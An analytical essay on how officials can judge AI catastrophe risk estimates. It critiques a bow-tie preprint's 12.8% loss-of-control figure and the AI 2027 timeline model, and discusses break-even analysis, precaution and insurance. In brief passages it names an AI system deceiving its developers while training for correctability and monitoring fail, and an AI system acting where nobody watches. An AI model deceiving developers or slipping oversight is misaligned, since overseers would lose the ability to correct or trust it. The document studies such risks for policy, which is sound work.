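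American bank regulators went further. Their 2011 guidance told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who are competent, have no stake in the answer and have enough power to get the model changed. Of these three conditions, reviewers of AI risk reports most often lack the power to get the model changed. In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

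The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz worked on problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* applies that phrase to AI. In 1990 Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed a notation for numbers called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. SaferAI's estimate of the number of ransomware gangs would have the numeral 10, the unit "gangs making this kind of attack" and a spread of 1 to 40. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree is a set of scores, often from 0 to 4, for how somebody arrived at it. A direct count would score near the top, but the estimate of ten gangs would score fairly low because SaferAI introduces several of the percentages behind it with "let's assume".

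Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who spent much of his career at the European Commission's research centre, developed sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis means changing a risk model's inputs or assumptions to see how far its answer moves. A sensitivity auditor also asks who wanted the model, what it leaves out, and whether the modeller understated the uncertainty in the inputs to keep the range of answers narrow enough to be useful.

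There is little evidence that any of these aids improves decisions. JPMorgan was already subject to the 2011 guidance when its own reviewers approved a new model for measuring trading risk in January 2012. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller, and the bank lost about $6 billion on the trades that year. The Dutch environmental assessment agency adopted guidance that drew on NUSAP after a statistician there publicly accused it in 1999 of relying on models instead of measurements. This shows that the agency found the method useful, but not that its advice improved. An audit can expose a weak number, as when Saltelli and a colleague used similar methods on the Stern Review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, and argued that its cost estimates were too fragile to support its conclusions.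 But nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether officials who use any of these aids decide better than officials who don't.

### Eight questions to ask

The questions below draw on all four aids. An official can email each one to a developer and judge most of the answers without mathematics.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly would have to happen, by when, and under what conditions? | "An attack using our system that kills 50 or more people during 2027, with today's safeguards" | "A catastrophe" |
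| Which inputs are data and which are guesses? | A list that gives a source for each measurement and a name for each guess | "All our inputs come from the literature" |
| Which input or assumption moves the answer most? | "The number of gangs. With one gang the damage is $10 million a year, and with 40 it is $410 million" | "We varied the inputs by 10% and the result is robust" |
| What result would have given you a different figure? | "If 25% of novices had succeeded with AI and 5% without it, we would have said 0.7% instead of 0.2%" | "We considered all the evidence" |
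| When did the figure last change, and why? | Old figures with dates, and the evidence behind each change | A new figure with no mention of the old one |
| Who else has estimated this without seeing your answer? | Two models built separately, with the differences explained | "Outside experts reviewed our work and agreed" |
| What has this method predicted that we can already check? | Dated forecasts with the outcomes, including the misses | "Nothing like this has ever happened" |
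| Why so many digits, or so narrow a range? | "Our experts ranged from 1% to 20%, so we do too" | "The model gave 12.8%" |

A complete claim can still mislead if the event is defined so narrowly that it hardly ever happens. The Reactor Safety Study's comparison with meteors was precise about the event but counted only people who died soon after the accident. It helps to ask for the probability of the next most serious outcome as well.

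Asking which inputs are guesses works best if the official then opens a few of the citations, because the easiest way to hide a guess is to add a footnote. Anyone who can read the cited page can check whether the number is there. SaferAI's reviewer caught the falsified probabilities, but was a specialist. An official would probably catch an input with no source more easily than one with a real source and a wrong value.

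A modeller can easily rig a sensitivity analysis, or get it wrong by accident, by changing the inputs one at a time. This hides what happens when several inputs are wrong in the same direction, and Saltelli has pointed out that the problem gets much worse as models grow. With ten inputs, changing one at a time stays within a region that contains about 0.25% of the possible combinations. An official should therefore ask what happens when all the pessimistic values occur together. The official should also ask what happens if the modeller uses a different curve or adds another route to harm, because many analyses vary the numbers but not the structure of the model.

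Asking what result would have changed the figure is a plain version of the falsifiability test that puzzled American judges. It identifies numerology more directly than the other questions do. NASA's managers could not have answered it for their Shuttle figure. A developer can game it by naming a result that nobody will see, or one that will arrive long after the decision, so the official should ask for one due within a year. An honest forecaster may have no good answer for extinction by 2100. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk found that even its best questions about the next few years would barely narrow the gap between the two sides.

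The evidence is better for checking how forecasters revise their estimates. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that in a large forecasting tournament, people who revised their probabilities often and in small steps tended to be more accurate than people who made rare, large revisions. A forecaster can fake this pattern with small, meaningless changes. The figure can also stay the same while the event it refers to changes, or the reverse, as happened with Amodei's p(doom). Revisions that always go in the same direction are also a bad sign, because someone who expects to lower an estimate next year should lower it now.

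A second team's answer is valuable only if the team had a chance to disagree. Often the second team starts from the first team's figures or from the same few sources. The ammonia-plant teams disagreed widely, so a developer that reports close agreement on a much harder problem should be able to explain how the second team worked.

Successful predictions should be the best evidence that a model is sound, but only if they were made before the outcome, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any past record. Somebody other than the forecaster should keep the list, since a forecaster could otherwise make a hundred predictions and mention only the ten that came true. The predictions also have to depend on the same knowledge as the risk estimate. The 2022 tournament suggested that a good record on AI test scores adds little support to a forecast of human extinction.

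Extra digits are a weaker warning sign than they seem. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues showed that rounding the forecasts of the best geopolitical forecasters made them less accurate, so those forecasters could tell 57% from 60%. They had hundreds of past questions to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophe. This is also the easiest check to game, since "roughly one in eight" sounds modest but may come from the same calculation as 12.8%. The width of the range matters more than the digits, particularly if the range is narrower than the disagreement among the experts who supplied the inputs.

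### A 12.8% chance of losing control

In a June 2026 preprint, researchers estimated a 12.8% chance that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. They used a bow-tie diagram, which engineers draw with the causes of an accident on the left, the accident in the middle and its consequences on the right. Each path through the diagram has barriers that might block it.

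The preprint has six threats on the left. For an AI system that deceives its developers, for instance, the authors assume a 20% chance that the threat arises, and then chances of 60%, 50% and 45% that three barriers fail. These barriers are training the system to accept correction, monitoring it, and other alignment techniques. Multiplying gives

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027,

or 2.7%. The six threats add up to 12.4%. A Monte Carlo simulation, with input ranges that lean slightly upward, gives 12.8%.

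The paper helpfully lists every input in a table, so anyone with a calculator can redo the central estimate and most of what follows.

Unlike many such claims, this one has a date, but it has no test that an observer in 2070 could use to tell whether humans had lost control. All 23 inputs to the 12.8% are judgements, and about half have a note in the table that the cited sources contain "no direct quote" for the value. For example, one source recommends export controls on AI hardware. The table combines this with an inference from a second source to get a 40% chance that controls on computing power will fail. But a source might recommend export controls just as strongly if that chance were 5% or 90%.

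The authors' sensitivity analysis gave 8.2% with all six threat probabilities at their low values and 17.9% with all six at their high values. A reader can see without calculating anything that both results are well outside the 90% range. Setting all 23 inputs to their low values gives about 4%, and setting them all to their high values gives about 30%.

The published range is narrow because the simulation picks each input independently. When one input is too high, another is usually too low, and the errors mostly cancel. The paper treats the narrow range as a sign of robustness. But the same people chose all the inputs, largely from the same few sources, so the inputs could easily all be wrong in the same direction. One of those sources gives a range of 10% to 80% for a similar event.

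The simulation also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which seems unlikely when the threat is an AI system clever enough to deceive people. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as the inputs allow, the same table would give 38%. The paper mentions that failures could be linked but doesn't calculate the effect. The method also adds up threats, so the answer depends on how many the modeller lists. Each threat contributes between 1.5 and 2.7 percentage points, so a modeller who listed twice as many would probably get about 25%.

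The authors report that their result agrees with expert estimates. This agreement is unsurprising because they derived several inputs from published probabilities of AI catastrophe, including a one-in-ten estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord.

The most reassuring figure in the preprint looks like a mistake. The authors estimate that if humans lose control, the expected severity of the consequences is 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, and they conclude that safety measures would limit the damage in most scenarios. But their formula multiplies each consequence by the chance of losing control, which they put at 12.8%. Without that factor, the inputs in the table give a severity of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds together six consequences that could all happen at once. The low score therefore mostly reflects the low chance of losing control, and gives no reason to expect a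 mild outcome if that happens.

This is numerology in the sense defined at the start. The true probability may well be close to 12.8%, but the diagram, the table and the simulation add no evidence for that beyond the opinions that went into them.

### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The story came with a statistical forecast of when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task a leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Many estimates of AI risk depend on a date like this.

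The simpler of the group's two methods used METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes and estimated when the horizon would reach the level of a superhuman coder. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland set that level at tasks that take a person ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The model then traced a curve from 15 minutes to the chosen level.

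In June 2025 a blogger called titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of that curve. The forecasters had given about 40% of their probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 months, then about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for *infinitely many* doublings is

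4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, AI systems become able to do tasks of any length in less than four years. The formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the level needed for a superhuman coder. When someone on Reddit changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

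The 10%, on the other hand, matters a great deal. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and if each took 15% less, after 30. The forecasters treated the 10% as certain and gave little reason for it. A graph they used to promote the forecast had 15% in its caption.

METR's data couldn't distinguish between very different forecasts. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 measurements then available, both fitted closely, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

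titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was going about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI, when Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The second method, which the forecasters preferred, had a different problem. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. They had tested whether the assumed maximum score made much difference and found that it didn't. However, every maximum they tried was higher than the score the AI system needed to reach. With a slightly lower one, it would never have got there.

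titotal's conclusion was that rough models like this are harmless until people treat them as rigorous and plan their lives around them. The critique had a mistake of its own, an accusation that the write-up had left out one of the inputs, which titotal withdrew. Careful readers don't find everything either. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader had earlier switched off the superexponential curve in the code because it looked suspicious, but had missed most of the other problems.

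The group replied briefly at the time and at length in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It admitted several errors and paid titotal $500 for finding them. The backwards test had exposed a bug in the code, which assumed that AI would make research about three times as fast by the halfway point to a superhuman coder. Lifland had meant it to be less than twice as fast. Correcting this made the median date nine months later. With all the fixes suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

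The group defended the superexponential curve. It argued that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so growth has to speed up at some point. It also argued that the later doublings should be easier, because a project of several years needs mostly the same skills as one twice as long, such as planning and noticing mistakes. It now thought it should have given superexponential growth *more* weight. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon to nanoseconds should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI system already is.

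These are decent arguments for expecting some acceleration eventually. They don't justify choosing 10% over 5%, and they apply mostly to very long tasks, whereas the forecast began at 15 minutes. Lifland compared the curve with his own intuitions and found it too aggressive at short horizons. The reply about nanoseconds is fair but limited, and it amounts to an admission that the forecasters had chosen the curve's speed to fit the present, so the date came mostly from that choice.

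The two sides disagree more deeply about what to do without good evidence. The group thinks everyone has to assume *some* date for AI's arrival, even when deciding whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal would rather make plans that work whatever happens. The group answers that such plans would also have to work if AI arrives soon.

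At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions went in both directions, which is a good sign.

The curve's shape still mattered in the new model. Thomas Kwa of METR examined the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and found that changing only how fast the doublings speed up could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative with eight inputs instead of 33 and no time horizons, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research was 2032. This gives some support to the group's general picture, but Kwa based his model on theirs, took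 many inputs from similar models and spent about 15 hours on it. He also doubted that anyone could test it on past data, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

By the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project itself wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It now also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers, and it gives the speed-up the most weight. A reader can redo Kokotajlo's version of the speed-up calculation. He thinks AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the gain starts at 0.04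 and takes about 44 months to reach 19. His evidence for the current speed-up includes surveys of Anthropic's staff, who he thinks probably overestimate it.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. That seems to give the agreement a bit too much weight, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and already had views about the answer. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that Lifland did look at one.

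So far, though, the predictions in *AI 2027* have held up better than its curve. The group's own grading puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and 75% would mean automated coding by mid-2027. It also lists misses, such as a Chinese national AI project that hasn't appeared. Although the forecasters are grading themselves, they wrote the predictions down in advance and in enough detail for others to grade them too. titotal was right that the model didn't justify the date, but the date may still turn out to be roughly correct.

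### The three documents compared

The table applies the eight questions to the bow-tie preprint, the original *AI 2027* forecast with its later history, and SaferAI's cyber models.

| Question | SaferAI's cyber models | Bow-tie preprint | *AI 2027* forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim complete? | Yes: dollars of damage a year from a specified attack | Partly: it has a date, but no test for "loss of control" | Yes: a defined ability and a range of dates |
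| Data or guesses? | Labelled. The baselines mix both, and every effect of AI is a guess | All guesses, many with citations that lack the number | The starting horizon is measured, and the curve is a guess |
| What moves the answer most? | Shown for the factors, less so for the structure | Shown for one group of inputs at a time | Not shown for the speed of acceleration until critics asked |
| What would change the figure? | No rise in ransomware once AI can do every task in one of the tests | No answer | Progress faster or slower than the story |
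| Has it changed with evidence? | Too new | Too new | Yes, in both directions |
| Second team? | Human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold | None, and its agreement with experts is circular | A simpler model gave a later date, but wasn't independent |
| Checkable predictions? | Yes, but too early to judge | None | Yes, at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace |
| Justified precision? | Ranges, with a warning against using the exact numbers | No | Wide ranges, but key inputs had no uncertainty at all |

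SaferAI's models do best, mostly because the researchers disclosed the weaknesses in their own work. But eight of the scenarios rely on simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues found that these gave more confident estimates than human experts did, especially about very capable AI systems, where there is the least evidence. The ranges for those scenarios are probably too narrow for very capable systems, which is where officials would most want to use them.

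The questions separate the *AI 2027* forecast from the preprint, though both look about equally impressive at first, with simulations, charts and long appendices. *AI 2027* had a badly supported curve, but events could contradict the forecast, and its forecasters changed their figures when critics and new data gave them reason to. Nothing that happens before 2070 would clearly count against the preprint's 12.8%.

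### What a careful fraud could fake

Suppose a consultant has read this list and wants to give a client a reassuring number. The consultant can define the event precisely but a little too narrowly, and can label every guess honestly while making all the guesses lean the same way. The sensitivity analysis can vary each input over a range that doesn't threaten the conclusion, and the consultant can report the result as a modest "between 0.1% and 1%". A friendly second team can start from the consultant's spreadsheet and get something similar. The consultant can also name a finding that would change the figure, but choose one that nobody is trying to obtain. These steps would satisfy six of the eight questions, and a consultant willing to wait could satisfy a seventh by building up a history of small revisions.

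Predictions are much harder to fake, because a consultant who has to publish forecasts of next year's incidents or laboratory results, and have someone else score them, needs either knowledge or a lot of luck to do well. Opening the citations takes the official very little time and catches a common kind of bluff. But it won't expose a fraud who honestly labels every guess as a guess, and the official then needs a specialist to judge whether the guesses are reasonable.

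A sound model only a few months old would fail different questions, because it has no record of predictions, no history of revisions and probably no second team. The Reactor Safety Study had none of these in 1975, yet Budnitz later thought its accident frequencies had held up. The Shuttle engineers, whose estimate was far better than their managers', answered from experience and would have had trouble answering half the questions.

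Which checks an estimate fails therefore matters. A new model can't have a track record, but on the day they publish, its authors can define the event, separate data from guesses, show which inputs affect the answer, say what evidence would change it, and give an honest range. A model's newness doesn't excuse them from doing any of this. If only the track record is missing, the model may be good, but nobody can tell yet.

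These conclusions come from a handful of cases, several of them chosen with the outcome already known, so the list of eight questions has no track record. The research on juries gives some reason for hope, since step-by-step explanations did help jurors. Researchers could test the list fairly cheaply by giving officials old risk estimates with the names removed and the outcomes hidden, letting half the officials use the eight questions, and seeing which half picks out the better estimates.

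## What should an official do with a number that fails the checks?

An official who applies the eight questions to the preprint with the 12.8% figure and rejects the figure knows as much about the risk as before reading it. Losing control of AI by 2070 could still be very unlikely, or more likely than not. Officials can easily slip from "this estimate is worthless" to "there is nothing to worry about", particularly when doing nothing is cheaper.

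Deciding without a number doesn't avoid the problem either, because the decision still implies a number, as defenders of forecasting point out. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases an AI system and so accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. An official can often work out roughly what number a decision implies, and then ask whether anyone believes it.

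### Break-even analysis

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and makes a $1 trillion disaster less likely. It is worth the money if

cut in probability × $1 trillion > $1 billion,

so it has to cut the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. The official doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 12.8%, only which side of a line it is on. If the safeguard would remove half the risk, the line is at 0.2%. If it would remove a tenth, the line is at 1%. Somebody who rejects the first of these safeguards as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%.

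Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has long advocated this method for rules whose benefits an agency can't quantify. The agency asks how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost. The White House budget office recommends the method as one aid among several, but Sunstein would use it to decide most such cases. A RAND report from October 2025 applied the same logic to AI, examining "what must be true" for different measures to justify their costs.

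Break-even analysis can make a disagreement between experts irrelevant. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at 3% and another puts it at 0.4%, about the same gap as between the two groups in the 2022 tournament. A safeguard that removes half the risk cuts it by 1.5 percentage points if the first expert is right and by 0.2 points if the second is. Both cuts exceed the break-even point, so both experts should support the safeguard. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the cuts are 0.3 and 0.04 points. Only the first exceeds the break-even point, so the official has to choose between the experts.

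The cost and the risk must cover the same period. If the $1 billion is a yearly cost, the 0.1-point reduction must be in the yearly risk. Comparing one year's cost with the reduction in risk over 25 years could make the safeguard look 25 times more cost-effective than it is. The official also needs some evidence of how well the safeguard works, though that is usually easier to test than the total risk.

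### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that society can absorb a loss and average it out over many decisions. That is reasonable for most cyberattacks. But nobody can undo an extinction or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, while a government that delays a release for a year can still allow it later. This is a reason to give up more than the break-even amount to keep options open, and the formula omits it.

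The arithmetic also stops being useful when the disaster is extinction. At $8 million a life, the value implied by GovAI's bioterrorism model, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $64,000 trillion, and a $1 billion safeguard would pay for itself if it cut the probability by one in 64 million. Nobody can tell whether a safeguard does that, so almost anything described as protection against extinction would pass the test. The test works better for disasters that are huge but limited.

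The break-even point also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that would go bankrupt after losing $100 billion has no financial reason to care about the other $900 billion. For the developer to break even, the safeguard must cut the risk by one percentage point, ten times the cut society needs, so the developer could honestly conclude that a safeguard isn't worth buying when it is worth it for society. A safeguard can also harm outsiders, such as patients who wait longer for a drug that AI would have helped to discover.

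Finally, people tend to forget whatever they can't quantify. One legal scholar examined a sample of the US Environmental Protection Agency's cost-benefit analyses and found that 80% left out benefits the agency described as important, or potentially important, because it lacked the data. The Center for Progressive Reform has published proposed White House guidance that would have agencies emphasize deep uncertainty, instead of treating it as an afterthought, when they can't quantify the likelihood of an outcome.

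### Ranking, thresholds and margins

One position is that officials should use weak numbers to rank options but not to set limits, much as the US nuclear regulator told its staff in 1979. Koessler and colleagues note that estimates in a common unit, such as expected deaths, can help a company divide its safety budget sensibly even if it has no risk threshold. Ranking works best when the same errors affect all the options. If SaferAI is wrong by a factor of four about the number of ransomware gangs, the estimated benefits of two defences against those gangs are wrong by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Errors in estimates for ransomware and epidemics are largely unrelated, so they could change how the two rank.

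Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. A company or regulator would first choose a risk threshold, then use risk models to find the capabilities at which an AI system would probably exceed it. The company would mainly rely on these capability thresholds, because it can test capabilities more reliably than it can estimate risk. If a risk estimate still exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Choosing the risk threshold in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the system poses is acceptable.

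This is a sensible compromise, but it can hide a bad number as well as limit its influence. A capability threshold derived from a baseless estimate is still arbitrary, but it looks more solid because the tests are real. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax, if it has good reasons to think the estimates are unreliable. A company will find such reasons more easily when the estimate is inconvenient. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge the incentive to produce low estimates, and suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors.

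Even with a perfect estimate, an official would still have to decide where to set the limit on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit.

Other experts seem to agree with much of this. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The idea that companies should examine a system further before release if the system exceeds a risk threshold averaged 1.49, and letting companies alone set thresholds averaged −1.43. Most also thought companies should disclose any breach publicly. But they didn't ask participants whether thresholds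 were a good idea, and some volunteered that they might not be. One respondent to a parallel public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Schuett also co-wrote the earlier proposal, so the survey isn't a wholly independent check on it.

Engineers often deal with doubtful numbers by adding a safety margin. If competent teams' estimates tend to differ tenfold, a regulator willing to tolerate a 1% risk could insist on an estimate below 0.1%. This only helps if the estimate is roughly right, because an arbitrary number could be wrong by any amount.

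When a number fails the checks, an official would do better to require several safeguards that don't depend on it. The official then has to ask whether the safeguards share a weakness, as with a reactor's emergency pumps. That is hard to judge, but easier than the probability of catastrophe. British safety law adds a rule that is useful, though critics find it vague. Even when a risk is below the level that is unacceptable regardless of cost, a company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing so is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

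*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for planning on the assumption that AI accidents will keep happening. Firms and countries that are good at limiting the damage could then do better than whoever builds the most advanced systems first. Backup systems and emergency plans are useful in many kinds of disaster, so an official can justify them without deciding which kind is most likely, though they do little against a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

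Some people would put publication and incident reporting ahead of thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, for example, asks companies to publish more of their evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends sharing information about AI incidents, running regular exercises with government and industry, and reviewing each incident. Records of near misses would also give future risk models some real data. But a company can report only what it notices, and Anthropic took months to find some of its own incidents. Reporting also works best when small accidents come before large ones, and nobody knows whether that is true of the worst AI risks.

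### Precaution

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, regulators should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows it is safe. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* gives the example of genetically modified food, which many Europeans wanted to regulate strictly because its effects were uncertain. Many Americans answered that the likely benefits far outweighed the likely harms.

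Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions it requires. Restricting AI might delay medical discoveries or let a more reckless country take the lead, and nobody can prove that those harms won't happen either. People who find the principle clear are usually considering only one of the risks.

Some defenders of the precautionary principle rely on the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version withstands Sunstein's objection, but officials must still work out which measures are cost-effective. Other defenders treat the principle as a rule about the burden of proof, like the one drug companies face.

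The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would reserve precaution for cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would lose relatively little by avoiding it. Sunstein has accepted something close to this for catastrophes. AI extinction arguably meets the first two conditions, so the dispute is about the third. A requirement to test a model before release meets it easily, because people would lose little. A ten-year ban doesn't meet it if AI would have cured major diseases in that time, and people disagree about that almost as much as they do about extinction. The case for precaution is therefore much clearer for safeguards that give up little than for those that give up a lot.

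### Asking insurers

An insurer's price might substitute for a number nobody trusts, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, but insurers may be unwilling or unable to cover some AI risks. Several start-ups are helping insurers to price AI risk, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI whose author works for one of them. However, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes established insurers as backing away. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports a warning in the company's share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

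Where insurance does exist, officials can learn little about the largest disasters from its price. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and the yearly chance of a claim that large is 0.1%, the insurer needs about $1 million a year to cover it, whether the disaster would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but absorb losses if a specified disaster happens. The return would roughly indicate how likely investors think that disaster is, although they also charge for bearing the risk. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters and charge them according to their risk, but admits that the financial argument fails for existential risks, because the government couldn't pay either.

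*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes getting estimates from insurers without waiting for them to sell policies. The proposal is modelled on the US terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate their losses and how these would be split between them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. An outside firm combines the insurers' estimates and removes their names.

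Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors want the government to do the same with AI disasters. Insurers already employ people who estimate damage, and can be required by law to take part. More than 700 insurers took part in the terrorism programme in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

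The answers would mainly be about severity, because the terrorism exercise estimates what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. An official could use an AI version to replace the invented $1 trillion loss in the break-even example, but not to find out whether a safeguard cuts the risk by 0.1 points. The loss estimate would still be useful because it determines how much the safeguard must cut the risk to break even. The losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion, and with a loss of that size the $1 billion safeguard would have to cut the probability by about 0.4 points.

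The totals would probably understate society's losses, because insurers count only what their policies cover. Insurers also don't have to sell policies at the prices their answers imply, so they lose nothing directly by answering carelessly. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster might spread across the world in ways a bombing doesn't, but note that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in late 2001. They expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears. An exercise limited to losses can't do much to calm them, since the most far-fetched scenario may also be the most expensive.

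### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a method that adds the missing probabilities. One team writes a detailed account of a disaster, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is and what it would cost. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to choose a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory, and leaves traces of the agent in twenty New York subway cars. The organisers combine the estimates, publish them with the account, and start again with a new disaster. The underwriters revise their figures as real incidents happen.

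An invented set of three scenarios shows what the result would look like:

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | 1 in 100 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Attack on the power grid | 1 in 1,000 | $300 billion | $300 million |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 50,000 | $5 trillion | $100 million |

The total is $600 million a year. If the true chance of the epidemic is one in 1,000, its share rises to $5 billion and the total to $5.5 billion. The total therefore depends most on the epidemic's probability, which is also the one the underwriters have the least evidence for.

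Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is the best part of the design. A writer's job is to imagine something frightening, and an underwriter who didn't invent the story is freer to call it nearly impossible. But the underwriters would have to judge a class of events, because any one detailed story has practically no chance of coming true exactly as written.

The paper includes a mathematical argument that speculation improves risk estimates. Suppose an analyst who relies on experience has a 30% chance of thinking of the power-grid attack unprompted. On average, that analyst misses 70% of the attack's expected loss, or $210 million a year. But the calculation assumes the underwriters' estimates are correct on average, which is what an official would want to know. Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check". They also argue that underwriters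 will calm exaggerated fears, but this assumes that underwriters make smaller errors about larger disasters, even though they will probably have less evidence about them.

The method can't account for a disaster that nobody has imagined, and the writers may keep returning to the kinds they already know. The basic model also treats disasters as unrelated, though one attack may make another more likely. Publishing the stories could give ideas to criminals, or to an AI system that might do something nobody is watching for. Carpenter and colleagues also warn regulators against imposing the harshest restrictions just because somebody has imagined the end of the world.

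The stories may be more useful than the prices. In the subway example, the attacker has to ask an AI system for a particular kind of molecule and then get into a laboratory, and the authorities could watch for either step even if they don't believe the underwriters' probability. To test whether the probabilities are reliable, the organisers could include smaller incidents that might happen within a year, such as a two-day cloud outage, and score the underwriters on those.
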